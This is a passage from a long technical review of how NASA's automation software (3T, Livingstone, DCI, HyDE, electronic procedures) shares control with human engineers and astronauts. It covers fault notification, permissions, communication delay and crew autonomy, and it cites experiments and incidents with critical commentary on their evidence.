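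A command that the software skips can't fail, so no failed operation would have revealed that the pump was running. The age of the record would still have revealed it, provided that handing back the pump marks everything the engineer could have touched as out of date. The software would then stop the pump, wait for the pressure reading to confirm that it had stopped, and check the valves and the tank before restarting the reverse-osmosis unit. If the engineer had closed a hand valve that has no sensor, the software could find out only by asking the engineer.

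Software can also track a person's work as it happens. Dorais and colleagues describe a 3T program that followed astronauts as they checked out the space shuttle's robot arm on two flights, in November 1996 and February 1997. It ran on the ground using the shuttle's telemetry, without the crew's knowledge. It kept track of their progress even when the radio link dropped out or the astronauts skipped a procedure. The paper gives no error rate. The method works only for actions that show up in the telemetry, so it might miss someone opening a pump with a wrench.

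### Plans, steps and direct commands

People can intervene at each of 3T's tiers, and the lower they do so, the more of the checking they have to do themselves.

At the top level of control, a person approves or changes a plan. Dorais and colleagues describe an imagined day on Mars when the crew finds that the evaporator's wick needs replacing earlier than scheduled. The crew gives the planner the new requirement, reviews the plan it produces and asks for changes until the plan is acceptable. On the robot arm, a user could also interrupt a plan already under way, and the planner then accommodated the user's requests as far as fixed safety limits allowed. This approach suits decisions that can wait, but not urgent ones such as stopping a pump immediately.

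In the middle tier, a person performs or authorises a single step. By default, the robot arm's software asked the user before each basic operation whether the robot or the human would do it. The user could also take over all the remaining steps or leave them to the robot. A person always had to do a few steps. For example, the gripper was not dexterous enough to remove the protective blanket over the work area, so the software did not offer the robot as an option. Asking before every step is reasonable when replacing a battery, but it would be too disruptive for a water system that makes adjustments day and night for a year.

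At the lowest level of control, a person drives the hardware directly by activating a skill. This is the quickest way to move a valve, but it bypasses the procedures that put actions in a safe order. Bonasso and colleagues had 3T stop the recirculation pump and turn another valve to relieve the pressure downstream before it turned the reverse-osmosis unit's main valve to its purge position. An engineer who turns the main valve directly has to remember to do both first.

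*Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, by Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, proposes granting authority according to how much of the equipment a command would affect. Someone with permission to command one subsystem would not automatically be able to change the whole system. The software would also reconfigure the automation before a person took over, so that automatic commands would not conflict with manual ones. The paper describes a design under investigation and reports no results from using it.

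### When the software asks for help

The Adjustable Autonomy Testbed at Johnson Space Center was a simulated life-support system for testing software that worked with people to handle faults. *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed* (Malin and Schreckenghost, 2001) describes a version that combined 3T with Livingstone, the diagnostic program from Remote Agent. It controlled three simulated machines. The first removed carbon dioxide from the air, the second combined the gas with hydrogen to make water and methane, and the third split the water into oxygen and hydrogen.

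In the demonstration, either a blower or a heat exchanger in the first machine turned off unexpectedly. Livingstone diagnosed the fault from temperatures. For example, if the software had turned the heat exchanger on but the air passing through it got no cooler, Livingstone diagnosed the heat exchanger as off. The sequencer turned the blower back on automatically, but it prompted a person to turn on the heat exchanger. Once Livingstone reported that the fault was gone, normal control resumed.

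This is a better way to end a handover than the one in the pump example, because the software waited for a new diagnosis before it carried on. It still relied partly on the person, whose tasks included telling the system the heat exchanger's state. The developers had also chosen the faults and built the simulated equipment. Malin and Schreckenghost report no trials with users, so the demonstration is evidence that the programs could work together, but not that they would help people diagnose or repair faults better.

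The testbed also had electronic procedures for manual commands, which listed the conditions that should hold before each step and the effects to expect afterwards.

### Starting from the written procedure

3T's designers had started with automation and then made room for people. The problem was the opposite on NASA's crewed missions, where people already did nearly everything by hand from written procedures. *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2006) proposed writing these procedures so that either a person or a computer could carry them out.

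By 2008 the group had a working prototype of the step-by-step settings described earlier. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, in *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, explain how it handled a step under each setting:

- **Manual:** the software marks the current step on the display and waits for the person to report that it is done.
- **Automatic:** the software checks that the necessary conditions hold, sends the command and watches the telemetry for the expected effect.
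- **Consent:** the software asks for permission and then proceeds as for an automatic step. If the person refuses, it stops running the procedure.

A refusal could leave equipment half reconfigured, and a person would then have to finish the job by hand. The manual setting also has a weakness, because the software relies on the person to report correctly that a step is complete. It can detect a mistake only if a later step checks a condition that the mistake affects.

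The people who write a procedure decide beforehand which steps may be automatic. Some steps can't be automated, because no sensor would show whether the command had worked or because the response has to come within milliseconds. Flight rules may reserve others for people. Within those limits, only a person can change whether a step is automatic. Dorais and colleagues used a looser definition, under which software could also change its own level of autonomy.

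It is also less flexible in its timing. Users were meant to adjust the settings before starting a procedure, and the developers tested the prototype that way. A flight controller who began to distrust the automation halfway through could cancel the procedure, but the developers did not test switching the remaining steps to manual while it was running.

Before software could safely run a written procedure, somebody had to add the conditions missing from its text. Closing an isolation valve before opening a flow valve may be essential, while another pair of steps may be in a certain order only because people find it easier to learn. The written procedures did not distinguish between these cases because staff learned the difference in training.

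A mission could increase automation one step at a time. The developers argue that if NASA certified the manual and automatic versions of a procedure together, changing the automation setting later would not require another costly certification. That is plausible, but they did not test it by putting a procedure through certification.

The developers tested the software on a detailed simulation of the International Space Station in which a power switch trips unexpectedly and everything downstream loses electricity. The procedure diagnoses the cause and closes the switch again if that is safe. They ran it once with all 16 steps manual and once with eight of them automatic, and it worked both times. The second run seemed faster, mainly because nobody had to click through displays to find each reading. The developers call this evidence anecdotal and give no times.

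In a second trial, a supervisor in Houston commanded Centaur, a humanoid robot on a mobile base, with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds. The developers wrote 16 procedures and had evaluated five of them by publication. On the station, people normally confirm that one command has worked before they send the next. With Centaur, the developers were experimenting with sending several commands at once, which reduces the time lost to the delay but removes a check that would reveal outdated information about the robot's surroundings.

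Both ways of sharing control stayed in use. Bonasso's *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* reports on a year-long test in which 3T ran a waste-water distiller continuously and people could take over any part of it. *Procedure Automation*, by Schreckenghost, Bell and colleagues, describes PRIDE, a program for writing electronic procedures and dividing their steps between people and software. By 2020 Sierra Nevada Corporation was linking electronic procedures to schedules, telemetry and commands for Dream Chaser, its spaceplane for carrying cargo to the station.

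### Twenty-seven people in a simulated habitat

Measured results came later, from an experiment with 27 participants in a simulated planetary habitat. *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload* (Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of carrying out electronic procedures. In manual work, people performed every action. In shared work, people and the software divided the actions. In supervised work, the software performed the actions while people watched.

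The researchers expected automation to reduce people's workload but also their awareness of the situation. Participants did rate their workload highest for manual work, lower for shared work and lowest for supervised work. The researchers measured awareness by how quickly and accurately participants answered questions about the situation, and found no significant difference in awareness between the three conditions.

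This is mildly reassuring, but with 27 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of awareness. A simulated scenario also can't reproduce the situation that worried the Houston engineers, in which a supervisor leaves a healthy system alone for weeks and then has to repair it.

About 25 of the 27 participants preferred some automation. Fifteen chose shared work, even though supervised work was easier. This fits the Houston designers' view that people want to keep part of the job, but it isn't evidence that the participants would have handed a pump back in the right state.

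## How are supervisors kept informed when nobody is watching?

For most of the water-recovery test of 2001 and 2002, nobody was at the controls, and the responsible engineer was busy with unrelated work. If the control software, 3T, ran into a problem it couldn't solve, the engineer had to learn of it, work out within minutes what had happened and what 3T had already done, and decide what to do next.

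During the 91-day test in 1997, the rules allowed monitoring only from the control room, so 3T's alarms sounded there. By the water test, engineers could view the data from their offices. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that one engineer had first responsibility each week and checked the system three or four times a day, including weekends. Nothing alerted this engineer between checks.

Suppose the checks were at 7 a.m., noon, 5 p.m. and 11 p.m. A fault at a random moment falls in a gap of *T* hours with probability *T*/24, and then waits *T*/2 hours on average. The average delay before anyone notices is therefore

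(5² + 5² + 6² + 8²) / (2 × 24) ≈ 3.1 hours.

On this schedule, about one fault in six would go unnoticed for more than five hours, long enough to endanger the microbes in the biological water processor.

### An assistant for each engineer

The Houston group built the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction system (DCI) to close these gaps. It gave each engineer a personal software assistant. *Helping Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 2003) calls these assistants "ARIEL agents", after the spirit in *The Tempest*. The assistants ran separately from 3T so that notifying people would not slow down control of the equipment.

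Three engineers shared the work. The Prime dealt with problems first, and the Backup took over if the Prime could not respond. The Coordinator, who knew the system best, oversaw both. The Prime and Backup roles rotated every week.

A monitoring program searched 3T's data for significant events and sent each one to every assistant. The assistant then applied its notification rules. Each rule had a condition, such as "a communication fault in the life-support system", and instructions for presenting the notice. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, in *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy* (2005), list the choices:

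| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Timing | Immediately; when the person is available; only if the person looks for it |
| Emphasis | Demand attention; make the person aware without distracting them; none |
| Channel | Screen; screen at the next login; email; pager |

A serious fault changed the Prime's screen if the Prime was logged in, and set off a pager if not. The Backup's assistant only logged the same fault, so the Backup could carry on working. When the engineers rotated roles, their assistants loaded different rules. Engineers could add their own preferences, but these could not override a role's rules.

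If several rules matched one event, the assistant used the most urgent timing, the strongest emphasis and every channel that any of the rules listed. This was cautious, but adding a rule could make a notice more intrusive but never less. Anyone who wanted fewer interruptions had to find the rules responsible and narrow them.

The assistants also had to estimate where people were. They counted an engineer as online while at least one login was active, and took the location from the most recent login. The 2003 prototype also used satellite positioning outdoors. As a reading aged, the assistants widened the estimate from an office to the whole space centre and then to Houston. Once engineers were using DCI in the lab, the developers reduced this to three states: online, local and remote.

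### What an alarm leaves out

Suppose an alarm shows that the ultraviolet lamps in the post-processor, the last stage of water cleaning, are off. The lamps may have failed, or 3T may have turned them off because water stopped arriving. An engineer who had been watching would know which, but one who logs in five hours later may not be able to tell from the current readings, because the flow or pressure that would explain the alarm has since changed.

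DCI therefore recorded what happened around an event as well as the event itself. A program called CERA searched the data for patterns that experts had written in advance to describe particular situations. In the pattern for a protective shutdown of the post-processor, for example, the flow of air and water stops, the lamps go off, and then either the air flow or the water pressure at the inlet drops.

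It found this shutdown on 17 November 2004. A pump's relay switched off at 15:07, and by 15:08 all three lamps were off and the water pressure had fallen below its limit. The engineer saw a single entry for the shutdown and could open it to see each step and the readings behind it. Events that belonged to the pattern but had not occurred appeared in grey, which made shutdowns easier to compare.

A list of notices in time order could also show supervisors what had happened and why. In one example from the 2005 paper, a test began at about 6 p.m. on a Monday. The system shut down at 5:41 the next morning because its feed tank was empty, and restarted at 7:04. An alarm that read only "system shut down" would have been accurate, but it could have led someone to go to the lab to repair equipment that had just run out of water.

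Schreckenghost and colleagues also wanted summaries to connect each control action with its intended and actual effects. Supervisors could then tell whether 3T never commanded a valve to close, which points to the control software, or commanded it and the valve didn't move, which points to the valve. The readings may look the same in both cases.

*Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2004) uses researcher Mica Endsley's three-part definition of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen soon. An alarm helps mainly with the first, and CERA's summaries help with the second. To help with the third, DCI recorded daily figures such as the post-processor's average power use, the highest and lowest carbon levels in the water and how much of the resin beds' capacity had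 been used. Engineers still had to interpret the trends, because the same trend can mean different things in different situations.

CERA could summarise only situations that somebody had described beforehand. A new kind of fault would leave the engineer with separate notices and logged data, although people most need help with new faults. The developers adjusted the event definitions throughout the year-long test, partly because engineers changed their minds about what they wanted to see.

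These summaries plausibly help people catch up faster than raw alarms do, but the developers did not time anyone with and without them.

### A fault before dawn

The most critical fault DCI could detect was a loss of communication in the control system. It suspended the control software until somebody went to the water lab and reset it. In their 2003 paper, Martin and colleagues describe a demonstration of how DCI should handle this:

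1. The planner adds the repair to the Prime's schedule. The Prime is offline, so the assistant sends a page.
2. The Prime doesn't answer, and the assistant repeats the request more urgently.
3. There is still no answer. The assistant marks the task as failed, and the planner gives it to the Backup.
4. The Backup, who is online, accepts the task on screen and travels to the lab.
5. At the lab, she reads a summary of the fault and decides how to respond.
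6. Her assistant notifies her when the water system is back to normal. The Prime can read later what happened.

For urgent tasks, DCI required an explicit reply from the Prime and treated silence as a failure, whatever the reason. For routine tasks, it relied on weaker evidence, such as whether the engineer had gone to where the task had to be done.

Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe a real loss of communication in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* (2004). It occurred at 5:30 a.m. on 28 January 2004, the day the group began operating DCI in the lab. The group had one pager, which the Prime carried, and its battery was dead. The Backup had no pager, so reassigning the task to him would not have alerted him sooner. Staff who arrived at the lab before the Prime did noticed the problem but did not phone him, because they assumed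 he had been paged. The Prime found out when he arrived at work at 9:00.

The delay of three and a half hours was slightly longer than the average for the manual checks in the earlier example. DCI had detected the fault, but its first attempt to report it and its fallback both depended on the same pager. DCI had also made people less likely to help, since without it a colleague who saw the problem would probably have phoned.

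The group bought pagers for all the control engineers and reminded staff to phone even if DCI had sent a page. It also began sending critical notices by email as well as pager.

In March the developers simulated two more losses of communication. The engineers knew when the first fault, on 2 March, would occur. The test showed that the planner had allowed too little time for the repair, because engineers had to travel from offices outside the space centre. In some cases, travel took half the time a task needed.

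The engineers did not know when the fault on 4 March would occur. The developers chose a time when the Prime was in an important meeting and the Backup was in another meeting off site. The team still resolved the problem in about an hour, but the engineers found the page hard to interpret without the rest of DCI's information. That is a serious weakness in a message meant for people away from their computers.

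### Commanding from a distance

Engineers could reach DCI from home over a secure connection, so in principle they could also send commands from there. This created a risk that two people, or a person and 3T, would give the same equipment conflicting commands. Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso (2004), in *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans*, describe a central program that handled requests for permission to act. It granted permission for a part of the system only if nobody else held permission for

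- that part,
- anything inside it, or
- anything that contained it.

In a hypothetical case, a sensor shows at 2 a.m. that the water leaving the reverse-osmosis unit is getting dirtier. 3T regularly cleans the unit's membranes by reversing the flow, but the routine cleaning hasn't been enough. The reading crosses a limit, and a notification rule pages the Prime. She logs in from home, reads the summary and requests permission for an extra cleaning.

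If a colleague has permission to work on the post-processor, her request succeeds because the two units are separate. If the colleague has permission for the whole water system, DCI denies her request and lists the conflict, so she can phone the colleague. Once she has permission, 3T shuts down the reverse-osmosis unit to prepare it, and DCI reports that it is ready. She then orders the cleaning, and 3T carries it out. When she gives up her permission, 3T can return to its normal configuration.

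The permission program supported four activities, but people carried out only this cleaning through 3T. The other three required somebody at the equipment: clearing the biological processor's tubes, calibrating its pressure sensors and replacing the reverse-osmosis membranes. DCI still prepared 3T for these jobs. For example, before someone cleared the tubes, DCI suspended the automatic shutdowns that abnormal pressure would otherwise trigger.

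That kept 3T from interfering with the engineer, but the control software could not yet hold permissions of its own, so a person might interrupt a critical automatic operation without knowing it. Martin and colleagues planned to add that ability later.

The permission rule also blocked some work that would have been safe. Replacing the membranes affects the neighbouring units, so the rule locks the entire water system, even for someone who wants to do a compatible job elsewhere in it. The developers accepted this because their models weren't detailed enough to identify which jobs could safely overlap. They report that this caused no difficulty in the few cases they considered.

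A refusal was only a warning, because anyone could still walk up to the equipment and switch off a pump. That is defensible for life support, since a strict lock might stop somebody from acting in an emergency. Martin and colleagues were still building a way to override refusals in early 2004. The paper on extended operations, from the same symposium, describes the override as if it already existed, but the paper devoted to the permission program is probably more reliable on this point.

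The ground test that followed provides little evidence about any of this, because it covered only the post-processor, and all four supported activities involved the biological processor or the reverse-osmosis unit. The one critical fault that engineers dealt with during the test required a trip to the lab, so remote commanding remained largely untested.

### A year in the water lab

The test ran from January 2004 to January 2005. At first the developers restarted DCI three or four times a week to install new software. From June it ran for an average of 11 days between restarts, and sometimes for 30. A restart usually took less than ten minutes, so these interruptions took up less than 0.1% of the time.

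But important notices sometimes reached the engineers as much as ten hours late. The developers were surprised to find that pagers were unreliable for rare but critical messages. Engineers who needed a pager for nothing else forgot to carry it, replace the battery or turn it on. Before DCI, they had checked the equipment every few hours. Now they relied on DCI to contact them, so a dead pager could leave them uninformed for longer than if they had no notification system. The developers planned to look into cell phones.

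DCI also had faults. When the server that supplied 3T's data failed, it could crash every DCI process in the same Java virtual machine, including processes that engineers relied on to learn of problems. The developers changed the connection so that the other processes would keep running. Another error put duplicate tasks in people's schedules the day after a loss of communication. Until the developers could fix it, the Coordinator had to update the plan by hand.

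By spring 2004, DCI had supported seven tests of the post-processor, each lasting between 8 and 72 hours. It had reported three losses of communication. The one on 28 January was real, and those on 25 February and 7 April were false alarms. The Coordinator could set off a false alarm by working on the control system in the lab, so the Prime learned to check DCI's display of people's locations first and phone the Coordinator if he was in the lab.

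Schreckenghost and colleagues credit DCI with effectively distinguishing false alarms from real ones. Its display of people's locations helped, but the engineers made the distinction themselves, and they could do so only because they knew a common cause of false alarms. The display would not have revealed a faulty sensor.

Most of the other evidence comes from experience rather than measurement. The developers say they have "anecdotal evidence" that automatic reassignment made recovery faster than coordinating by phone, but they do not report the total number of notices, the rate of missed events or a comparison of recovery times. They had also worked as control engineers on these tests, so their favourable judgement is not independent.

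### Too many notices or too few

A notification rule has to balance the harm of missing an event against the cost of interrupting someone for nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a notice needs a response tonight, *L* the loss from leaving a real problem until morning and *c* the cost of waking somebody. If the person is certain to respond and prevent the loss, a page is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*.

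One of the three reported losses of communication was real. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but if one in three alarms were real, paging someone would be justified whenever the harm it could prevent was more than three times as bad as a disturbed night. The death of a microbe colony, which once set the water team back two weeks, is easily that bad, but a resin bed that is slowly losing effectiveness can usually wait until morning.

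This calculation treats each notice separately, but a run of false alarms also makes people less likely to respond to the next notice. The opposite problem arose during the year in the water lab, when notices were so rare that people stopped looking after the device that delivered them. A daily test page that required a reply would briefly interrupt people, but it would reveal a dead battery before a fault occurred.

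Notifying people one at a time interrupts fewer of them but takes longer. If DCI waited ten minutes after each of its two requests to the Prime, the Backup would hear about the fault 20 minutes late and would still have to travel to the lab. That delay matters little to the microbes, but it could be disastrous for a crew with a fire or an air leak. Paging both people at once would avoid the delay but disturb a second person for every false alarm. The developers were also considering giving the repair to whoever was available when the fault occurred.

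## Which decisions move from the ground to the crew when messages take minutes?

The engineers responsible for the Houston water system could drive to the lab when a pager went off. Flight controllers can't reach the International Space Station in person, but they can talk to its crew and command its equipment with almost no delay, so they make most of the decisions about running it. At Mars, a question and its answer can take 44 minutes, so the crew would have to make the urgent decisions. NASA has tested parts of this change with astronauts, in a simulated habitat in 2012 and later on the station.

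### What the ground does now

Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, split the response to a fault into detecting it, diagnosing it, choosing a remedy and carrying it out. More than 80 experts, with over 600 years of combined experience with the space station's systems, monitor the station. Astronauts don't normally have access to the data these experts watch, because monitoring isn't part of their job.

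When a reading looks wrong, engineers on the ground propose causes and test them, sometimes by changing equipment settings without the crew's knowledge. They then compare possible repairs, partly by how much crew time each would take. If an astronaut has to do the work, controllers follow along and often read out the steps. The astronaut often stops partway through to wait for the controllers to answer.

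Specialist planners on the ground and the station's international partners also write the crew's daily schedules, according to *Utilization of the International Space Station for Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test (CAST)*. A spacewalk takes months of planning and brings dozens of extra people into mission control. Karasinski (2022) notes that all this depends on nearly immediate communication and plenty of bandwidth.

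### A cooling pump stops

On 11 December 2013, a pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down automatically because the loop had become too cold. This put roughly half of the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Controllers began the restart procedure within minutes and told the astronauts to continue their normal work. Other controllers worked out what to switch off and what to cool another way.

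Half an hour later, they realised the loop was still too cold, although they had commanded a valve to make the fluid bypass the cooling entirely. The ground team worked on the problem around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts eventually had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk.

*Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) and *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) present a hypothetical version of the first two hours of this fault, in which four astronauts are on the way to Mars and messages take 20 minutes each way.

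| Task | On the station in 2013 | On the way to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the alarms | Controllers, each watching one system | The crew, facing more than 30 alarms |
| Restart the pump | Controllers | One astronaut, with a second checking the work |
| Decide what to switch off | Controllers, later helped by the crew | The other two astronauts |
| Test the valve | Controllers | The crew |
| Study the valve's history and manufacturing data | Engineers on the ground | Engineers on the ground |

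Even if Earth replied to the first alarm instantly, the reply would reach the crew 40 minutes after the alarm sounded. By then the crew would have had to restart the pump and notice that the loop was still too cold.

The ground could not safely test the valve either, because the spacecraft's condition might have changed completely by the time the command arrived. Engineers call this "commanding in the blind", and Parisi and colleagues assume the engineers would refuse to do it.

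The valve was the hardest part of the problem because it had jammed open despite the command to bypass the cooling. A crew that trusted the command and restarted the pump would circulate fluid cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger, which could cause a disastrous ammonia leak. Leaving the pump off would let equipment overheat. The crew would have to work out the valve's real position from the temperatures, under time pressure and without the people who knew the valve best.

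Parisi and colleagues describe their timeline as optimistic because the imagined crew gets everything right. Even so, restarting the pump and deciding what to switch off would occupy all four astronauts, and somebody would also have to keep Earth informed. If the alarms went off at night, the crew would have to do all this straight after waking up.

Most of the 12-day investigation could stay on Earth, because a 40-minute wait matters little to someone studying manufacturing records. Only the urgent tasks have to move aboard, whether or not the crew is good at them.

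### How long a delay can the ground work with?

Parisi and colleagues estimate which tasks have to move at which delay, based on past faults and on simulations:

| Round-trip delay | What changes |
|---|---|
| Near zero | The ground can command the vehicle and correct the crew immediately |
| About 3 seconds | The crew takes over tasks that need direct manual control, such as piloting |
| 5 to 10 seconds | The ground starts to lose its ability to oversee the crew's work |
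| 1 to 5 minutes | The crew makes some urgent decisions alone |
| About 10 minutes | The crew handles all immediate operations |

The last three rows are educated guesses, because no crew has flown with a delay of more than about three seconds. Astronauts on the Moon may soon face longer delays. Parisi and colleagues expect messages on new lunar missions to take 5 to 14 seconds for a round trip, longer than on Apollo, because NASA's communications network will add delay.

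A delay of a few seconds can make a warning useless. During Apollo 16, a controller noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told the astronaut's crewmate to fasten them before they caught on something. With a six-second delay each way, the straps might have snagged before the warning arrived.

Delays also add up when people have to talk through a procedure. After the explosion on Apollo 13, the ground believed that the main spacecraft had only 18 minutes of power left. The crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data in that time, although the data transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went and read out the changes, while the astronauts repeated them back and asked questions. If the work itself takes a time *w* and needs *n* exchanges that each have to wait for an answer, with a round-trip delay of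 *D*, the total is

*T* = *w* + *nD*.

For illustration, 20 such exchanges would add one minute with Apollo's three-second delay and nearly five minutes with a 14-second delay. With a 40-minute delay, the power would have run out before the first answer arrived.

### Two hours in a simulated habitat

In May and June 2012, four crews of four took turns in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up at Johnson Space Center, as part of a test for NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations project. Each commander had flown in space, and the other crew members were experienced trainers and flight controllers. A team of eight flight controllers supported the crews. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the test's design and results.

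Each run covered the same two hours of a quiet day on the way back from an asteroid. The crew had 12 activities, such as refilling a water tank for plants and inspecting the outside of the habitat with a camera. The researchers delayed messages by 50 or 300 seconds one way. (They also tried delays of 1.2 and 5 seconds but left out those results, because they couldn't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of practice.)

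There were five runs at each delay: one without surprises, two with equipment failures and two with a medical emergency. In one of the failures, a power converter went off while the display still showed its switch as on. The crews went through all ten runs with tools like those on the station, and then repeated them with four additions:

- text messages as well as voice;
- electronic procedures, which tracked the current step and could send commands;
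- a shared view of those procedures, so that controllers could follow the crew's progress without asking;
- software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure.

With the older tools, the crews' average workload rose from 3.25 at the shorter delay to 4.1 at the longer one, on a ten-point scale where any score above 3 means the workload should be reduced. With the new tools, it did not rise and may have fallen slightly. This difference in the effect of delay was statistically significant (*p* < 0.01).

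Crew members said they started new jobs while waiting for an answer about the last one, and then had to remember where they had left off. They could reread a text message but not a voice call. With the fault software, they had to wait less often. One crew member finished the procedure it recommended before the ground confirmed that it was the right one.

The new tools made it easier for flight controllers to coordinate with the crew, and people talked less. But the controllers also had more to watch, and some said this added to their work. Their workload was still higher at the longer delay.

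Crews completed only about one fewer activity at the longer delay, and the new tools made no clear difference. Frank and colleagues suggest that the participants had capacity to spare and tried harder. The participants rated the simulation's realism at 3.1 out of 5, mainly because the habitat's systems were much simpler than a real spacecraft's. The researchers therefore believe that they underestimated the harm delay would do, particularly in a serious emergency.

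The researchers may also have overestimated the benefit of the new tools. Every crew used the older tools first and then repeated the same combination of delay and scenario with the new ones, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researchers had already discarded the short-delay runs for a similar reason. They also introduced all four tools together, so nobody can tell which helped most.

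After a run with a five-second delay, Walheim, who commanded one of the crews, wrote that the delay "doesn't impact ops much" (NASA, *The Planning Science behind The Autonomous Mission Operations Research Project*, 2012). His note is compatible with the concerns about lunar missions, because on a quiet day the ground rarely has to stop somebody mid-action.

The medical emergencies required an ultrasound examination. An earlier study cited by Frank and colleagues found that experts could guide untrained people to good ultrasound images with a delay of up to five seconds. With a 300-second delay, an expert can comment on a finished image but can't guide the scan as it happens. The paper does not report separate results for the medical runs, so it provides little evidence about how well a crew could diagnose a patient alone.

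### Running a water analyser in orbit

The project then gave space station crews two small systems to manage: a machine that measures organic carbon in the drinking water, and the station's 23 general-purpose laptops. Frank, Iverson and colleagues report on the seven-month trial, which was under way in January 2015, in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*.

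A water analysis takes about three hours. Normally, engineers on the ground examine the results and decide whether the machine is working properly. During the trial, astronauts did this using new software that gave them plots, diagrams and recommended actions. If they had a question, they were supposed to consult the software before calling the ground.

One part of the software had learned from 46 earlier analyses what normal readings looked like, and it flagged unusual ones. Another, HyDE, diagnosed faults from a model of the machine's parts, much as Livingstone did.

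| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Crew: judge whether the machine had worked normally | 14 of 15 |
| Software: recommend upcoming activities | 28 of 31 |
| Software: judge whether the readings were unusual | 52 of 59 |
| HyDE: detect whether there was a fault | 59 of 59 |
| HyDE: give the correct diagnosis | 57 of 59 |

These scores overstate how well the crew and HyDE identified faults, because the machine usually worked. It had worked normally in 11 of the crew's 15 cases, so an astronaut who always answered "normal" would have scored 11. The crew recognised three of the four problems. Likewise, HyDE's score of 57 includes 55 analyses without a fault, and HyDE correctly diagnosed only two of the four faults.

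HyDE's two mistakes both involved faults that its model did not include. In one case, a container of chemical buffer was bad, which the developers had never considered. The crew correctly reported a problem but, like HyDE, recommended checking for water leaks. In the other case, a failure elsewhere on the station had made the cabin hot. HyDE had no data on cabin temperature and diagnosed a fault in the machine's own chiller. A controller with access to data from the whole station would have had a better chance of finding the cause.

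The software worked well for a familiar fault. When an underfilled sample bag stopped an analysis, the astronaut quickly found the cause and called the ground with the correct next step. The conversation was much shorter than in earlier cases of the same fault, which would help with a long delay.

Frank and colleagues call the trial "a complete test of crew autonomy", but the crews managed very little of the station, as the paper's own figures make clear:

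| | In the trial | Whole station, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Data items | 183 | 170,000 |
| Procedures | 19 | 4,000 |
| Planning constraints | 10 | 200 |
| Possible faults | 277 | 13,000 |

The crews spent at most ten minutes a week on the two systems and made little use of the laptop software. They also worked without a communication delay, and controllers could follow everything on copies of the software. The trial is good evidence that astronauts can use such tools on real equipment, but much weaker evidence that they could manage without help from the ground.

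On the station, the software sometimes took six times longer to process data than it had in ground tests. The program supervising it shut down tasks that seemed to be taking too long, which revealed a bug in the shutdown process. The team fixed the problem by changing the time limits.

### Letting crews plan their own day

If a repair takes an hour longer than expected, somebody has to rearrange the rest of the day. When messages to and from the ground take minutes, it would be faster for the crew to do this themselves, which is called crew self-scheduling. NASA's scheduling tool is called Playbook. The Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test on the space station was meant to let astronauts help build their own schedules, individually or together.

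Many constraints in a schedule aren't obvious from a list of activities. In the 2012 simulation, after the crew filled the plants' water tank, the water had to stand for two hours before eight hours of watering, and all of this had to finish before the crew got ready for bed. That left only about an hour to spare, so a crew that put off filling the tank until the afternoon would have missed the deadline. Replacing the air filters could wait much longer, because the rules called for it every 50 days but the filters were certified for 75. Planners on the ground know about such constraints, and a crew that plans alone needs software that accounts for them.

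The water-analyser trial included a small example of such software. It had to schedule a sample from a hose every week, a check of the machine's calibration every three months and a new waste bag after every six runs. The machine could run for no more than five hours a day, so two three-hour analyses could not take place on the same day. For an activity with a fixed interval *f*, last done on day *d*, the software recommended it for the week ending on day *t* if

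*t* − *d* ≥ *f*.

The astronauts could accept a recommendation, ignore it or request something else, but the ground made the final decision. The astronauts could not schedule anything themselves because the drinking water was too important.

Even this simple planner made three mistakes, one of which came from a flaw in its design. The crew had last tested a bag of water on 31 December, and the next test was due after 30 days. The ground had already scheduled that test for 2 February, but the software checked the schedule only through the end of the current week, so it recommended an extra test on 30 January.

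The other two mistakes occurred because the ground and the station had different information. In one, the ground had not sent up its latest list of activities. In the other, controllers had moved a calibration check forward by a week to suit a busy schedule, and the software did not yet have the change. Delay would make such mismatches more common, because each side could change the plan before hearing from the other. A crew that plans its own day therefore needs clear rules about which parts of the schedule it may change without asking.

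Long simulated missions have given crews more freedom. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* describes crews who worked with almost full autonomy in a simulated planetary base, with a 20-minute communication delay. TRACLabs' *Habitat Automation* describes four crews who each spent two weeks in another NASA habitat on a simulated trip to an asteroid. They used PRIDE, the electronic procedure software, to control simulated air, cooling and power equipment.

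Parisi and colleagues conclude from such missions that the crew's and the ground's understanding of a situation can quickly diverge in an emergency. But there is little evidence on emergencies. None of the earlier delay studies in simulated missions that Frank and colleagues reviewed in their paper on the 2012 test had included an equipment failure. Successfully planning several quiet weeks does not show that a crew could replan after losing half of its cooling.

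### Four astronauts and eighty experts

The main argument against moving too many decisions to the crew is that four people cannot know as much as the experts in mission control. Those 80 experts have a combined 600 years of experience, or about seven and a half years each, and most specialise in one system. Astronauts spend an average of 300 hours in simulators before launch, according to NASA. They have other training too, but they must divide it among every system on the spacecraft, along with science, medicine and spacewalks.

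They would also run out of time. Mission control has 22 kinds of specialist console. Watching all of them around the clock would take

22 × 24 = 528

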